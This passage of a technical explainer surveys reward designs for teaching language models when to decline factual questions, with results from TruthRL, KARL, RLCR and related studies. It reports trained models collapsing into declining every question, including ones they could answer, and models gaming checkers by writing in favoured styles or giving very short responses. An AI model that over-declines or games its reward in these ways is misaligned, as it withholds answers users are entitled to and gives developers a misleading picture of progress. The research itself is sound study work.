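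A penalty for errors is equivalent to partial credit for declining. Adding c to all three scores and dividing by 1 + c gives 1 for a correct answer, c / (1 + c) for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. The credit for declining then equals the threshold.

The middle score for declining reflects how the designer ranks the outcomes. The designer of a medical adviser might choose c = 9, and the designer of a quiz app c = 0. The score doesn't help with credit assignment, because "I don't know" contains no part of the answer, and making it more probable doesn't bring the model closer to a correct one. Partial credit for a program that passes some tests is a means to full success, so with unlimited training a designer might not need it. The middle level would still be needed, because without it the best policy is to guess. It is meant to change which policy is best, whereas with other graded rewards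 such a change is a risk.

### Binary and three-level rewards compared

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, trained two models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. Their binary reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". Their three-level reward was the same except that declining scored 0. They tested the models on CRAG and three other sets of questions, with and without retrieved documents to consult. These are averages over the four sets:

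| Model | Documents | Correct, binary | Correct, three-level | Wrong, binary | Wrong, three-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 28.6% | 18.6% | 70.6% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 36.7% | 31.0% | 63.3% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 47.9% | 37.6% | 50.1% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 52.2% | 44.4% | 47.7% | 18.8% |

The models trained on the binary reward declined at most 2% of questions, while those trained on the three-level reward declined between 37% and 69%. Adding the middle level reduced correct answers by 6 to 10 percentage points and wrong answers by 29 to 58 points. By these figures, the three-level models are better if a wrong answer does more than about 0.13 to 0.29 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

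The three-level models tended to decline questions they were likely to get wrong. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the three-level Llama model declined 84.5% of the time, while the binary one was wrong nearly every time. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, both three-level models still declined too rarely. They gave more wrong answers than correct ones, so with c = 1 a model that declined every question would have scored slightly higher.

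Wei and colleagues also tried scores of −0.5 and 0.5 for declining, which move the threshold to 25% and 75%. These are the results for Llama on CRAG, with documents:

| Score for declining | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for declining works best, but they measure success as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also counts declining as 0. If declining is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with 0.5 does better, with 51.6 points per 100 questions against 49.2 for the model trained with 0.

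### When a model declines everything

The same three-level reward can make a model decline far too often. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same two models on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. With the three-level reward, the share of declined questions rose quickly early in training and accuracy fell. In the run with the smallest batch size, 64, the model soon declined every question.

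Suppose three of the four responses in a group are wrong and one declines to answer. The scores are −1, −1, −1 and 0, so GRPO reinforces "I don't know" as strongly as it would a single correct answer among three wrong ones. Gao and colleagues found that early in training, groups containing only errors and refusals outnumber the other groups that could teach the model when to decline.

A single update of this kind is harmless, since the model should decline a question it can't answer. But "I don't know" is the same response to every question, so making it more probable on hard questions can also make it more probable on easy ones. Once the model declines everything, every response scores 0, so the groups are uniform and training stops.

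Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, tested whether training on hard questions makes a model stop answering easy ones. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of both, chosen so that answering every question would score below zero on average, and tracked 500 separate questions that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of attempting them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When they made it answer anyway, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, and the median stayed at 1.000.

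These runs used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that step can't have caused the collapse. The penalty for drifting from the original model didn't prevent it. Che and colleagues show that this penalty's effect weakens along with the reward signal as answers become rare. The average reward rises towards zero throughout, so a developer who watches only that curve would see steady improvement.

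A collapse isn't inevitable. Wei and colleagues' models avoided it, and Che and colleagues suggest this may be because the training questions were easy enough that answering all of them earned more reward than declining. A larger model in the same study collapsed by the tenth step but began answering again after more than 6,000 steps.

### Declining only when the whole group fails

Gao and colleagues' remedy makes the score for declining depend on the rest of the group:

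| Response | At least one correct answer in the group | No correct answer in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | – |
| Declined | −1 | 1 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1 |

This alone would still reinforce declining in groups of errors and refusals, so they train in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which produces no update when nobody in the group succeeds. The other half use the group-dependent reward, so the model doesn't forget how to decline. In the second stage, all questions use the group-dependent reward. These are the results on Natural Questions:

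| Model | Training | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Binary | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed three-level | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | *KARL* | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Binary | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed three-level | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
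| Qwen2.5-7B | *KARL* | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

Both stages are necessary. When Gao and colleagues used only the binary reward in the first stage, the Llama model stopped declining to answer and never started again, because it no longer produced any refusals for the second stage to reinforce. Without any binary reward in the first stage, correct answers fell from 42.7% to 36.0%.

*KARL* raises accuracy above the untrained model's while removing many errors, but it also changes when the reward favours declining over answering. Suppose a group has eight responses, the other seven all attempt an answer, and each attempt has a 20% chance of being right. The chance that all seven fail is about 21%. Declining then earns about −0.58 on average and answering earns −0.6, so the break-even point is near 20%, well below the fixed reward's 50%. If we score the Qwen models on the fixed reward's scale,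 the one that declined 83% of questions gets 6.8 points per 100 and *KARL* gets 2.1. With Llama, *KARL* scores higher, 26.0 to 23.4. Gao and colleagues report a different measure, which penalises heavy declining more, and *KARL* scores higher on it with both models.

*TIAR* (2026) keeps the 50% threshold. It estimates the chance p that the model will answer a question correctly, and at full strength it scores declining at 1 − 2p instead of 0. If p is 10%, declining scores 0.8 and answering averages −0.8, and at 90% these scores are reversed. Answering still has the higher average score only when p is above 50%, but the difference between the right choice and the wrong one is twice as large as when declining scores 0. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, also bases the score for declining on the estimated chance of failure, and lowers that score if the model starts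 to decline too much.

### When the size of the penalty disappears

A designer who wants a 90% threshold would set the penalty c to 9, but this choice may have no effect under GRPO, just as the size of partial credit can have no effect. The penalty's size matters only in groups that contain all three outcomes.

The threshold for answering can shift when the model rarely attempts an answer. Suppose one response in a group of 16 attempts an answer and the other 15 decline. For any c, the attempt gets an advantage of 3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong, so on average the update encourages answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Che and colleagues prove that this happens once the model answers so rarely that a group seldom has more than one attempt.

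In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) used this to explain why other researchers had failed to train one model to follow a threshold written in the prompt, with a matching penalty. That model had behaved the same way at every threshold. When He and colleagues repeated the experiment, groups with all three outcomes were rare and became rarer. They then stopped dividing by the standard deviation and scaled the rewards so that the largest penalties wouldn't dominate later in training. Their four-billion-parameter model then declined about 19% of questions at a threshold of 10% and about 49% at a threshold of 90%, while its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. When they put the division back, the model again ignored the threshold.

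### Counting a declined answer as a success

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, instead remove the middle level. Their reward is 0 if a response contradicts any of the documents they retrieve to check it, and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it scores 1, the same as a correct answer.

Under this reward alone, declining is the safest choice for every question, because an answer can never score higher than declining and may score lower. The method therefore depends on the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, answers wrongly 75% of the time, and declines 5% of the time. In the ideal solution, wrong answers nearly vanish while correct answers and declining keep their 4-to-1 ratio, so the model answers correctly about 80% of the time and declines about 20%.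 A real model can't perfectly separate its wrong answers from its correct ones, so it loses some correct answers too.

Chen and colleagues compared this reward with VeriScore, a graded score based on the share of a response's claims that the documents support. They started from two Qwen3 models that had already finished ordinary training:

| Model | Reward | Wrong claims in long responses | Wrong short answers | Score on AlpacaEval |
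|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Binary | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 |

The binary reward reduced errors more than VeriScore did and left the model's score almost unchanged on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers its responses to ordinary requests. When the 8B model wrote biographies, its average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, it declined to answer 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

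Chen and colleagues found that models trained on VeriScore wrote vague statements that were trivially true, or correct facts that had little to do with the request. The many levels weren't the only cause, because response quality still fell when they turned VeriScore into a binary reward with a threshold of 0.5. VeriScore also counts supported claims, while their own binary reward looks for contradictions. A fairer test of grading kept the binary reward's checker but asked it for a rating from 0 to 10, and the model learned to exploit that reward too, by writing in styles the checker rated higher.

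The binary reward could also be gamed. When the penalty for moving away from the original model was too weak, responses became very short, because a response with few claims contains few errors. Chen and colleagues didn't compare their reward with a three-level one, so it isn't clear which handles declining to answer better.

### Scoring the stated confidence

A designer can also have the model always answer and say how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, or RLCR. If the model states a confidence of q, the reward is

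reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the *Brier score*, which weather forecasters have long used. It is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability.

Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, but the model states 80%. If the answer is right, the reward is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. If it is wrong, the reward is 0 − 0.8² = −0.64. The average is 0.6 × 0.96 − 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.32. If the model states 60% instead, the two rewards are 0.84 and −0.36, and the average rises to 0.36. In general, when a model states its true chance of being right, its average reward is the square of that chance, so it also gains by choosing answers that are more likely to be right.

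Both terms are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0. The scoring rule also matters. If we replace the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another proper rule, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and states that confidence gets an average reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. It would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong with a confidence of 0, for a reward of 0.

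Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, and another on mathematics. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other subjects | Calibration error on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
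| HotpotQA | Binary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Binary | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR made stated confidence far more reliable, with almost no loss of accuracy, on the kind of question used in training. On other subjects the model was still overconfident, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. A separate classifier that estimated the binary model's chance of being right did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with a calibration error of 0.07, but it requires running a second large model.

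RLCR is closely related to the three-level reward. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if its stated confidence is at least t. An accepted answer scores 1 − t if it is right and −t if it is wrong, and a rejected answer scores 0. These scores are the three-level reward for a threshold of t, multiplied by 1 − t. He and colleagues prove that RLCR's reward is exactly twice this score averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For a correct answer with a confidence of 0.8, the average is 0.48, and doubling it gives the 0.96 above. A designer using RLCR therefore doesn't have to fix the penalty for an error before training, because each user can choose a threshold afterwards.

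The model has to answer every question during training, so it also can't learn to decline everything. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than RLCR does, because with RLCR's equal weights, a model that is always wrong and says so has no gradient to improve its accuracy. They doubled the weight on correctness and trained on the mixture of easy and hard questions that had made their other model stop answering. The share of questions on which the model was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%.

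Direct comparisons between RLCR and a threshold in the prompt have given mixed results. He et al. scored both methods as a user would, averaging over thresholds from 0 to 90%. RLCR scored higher with a 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 versus 0.214), but the threshold in the prompt scored higher with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 versus 0.236). Each result comes from a single training run.
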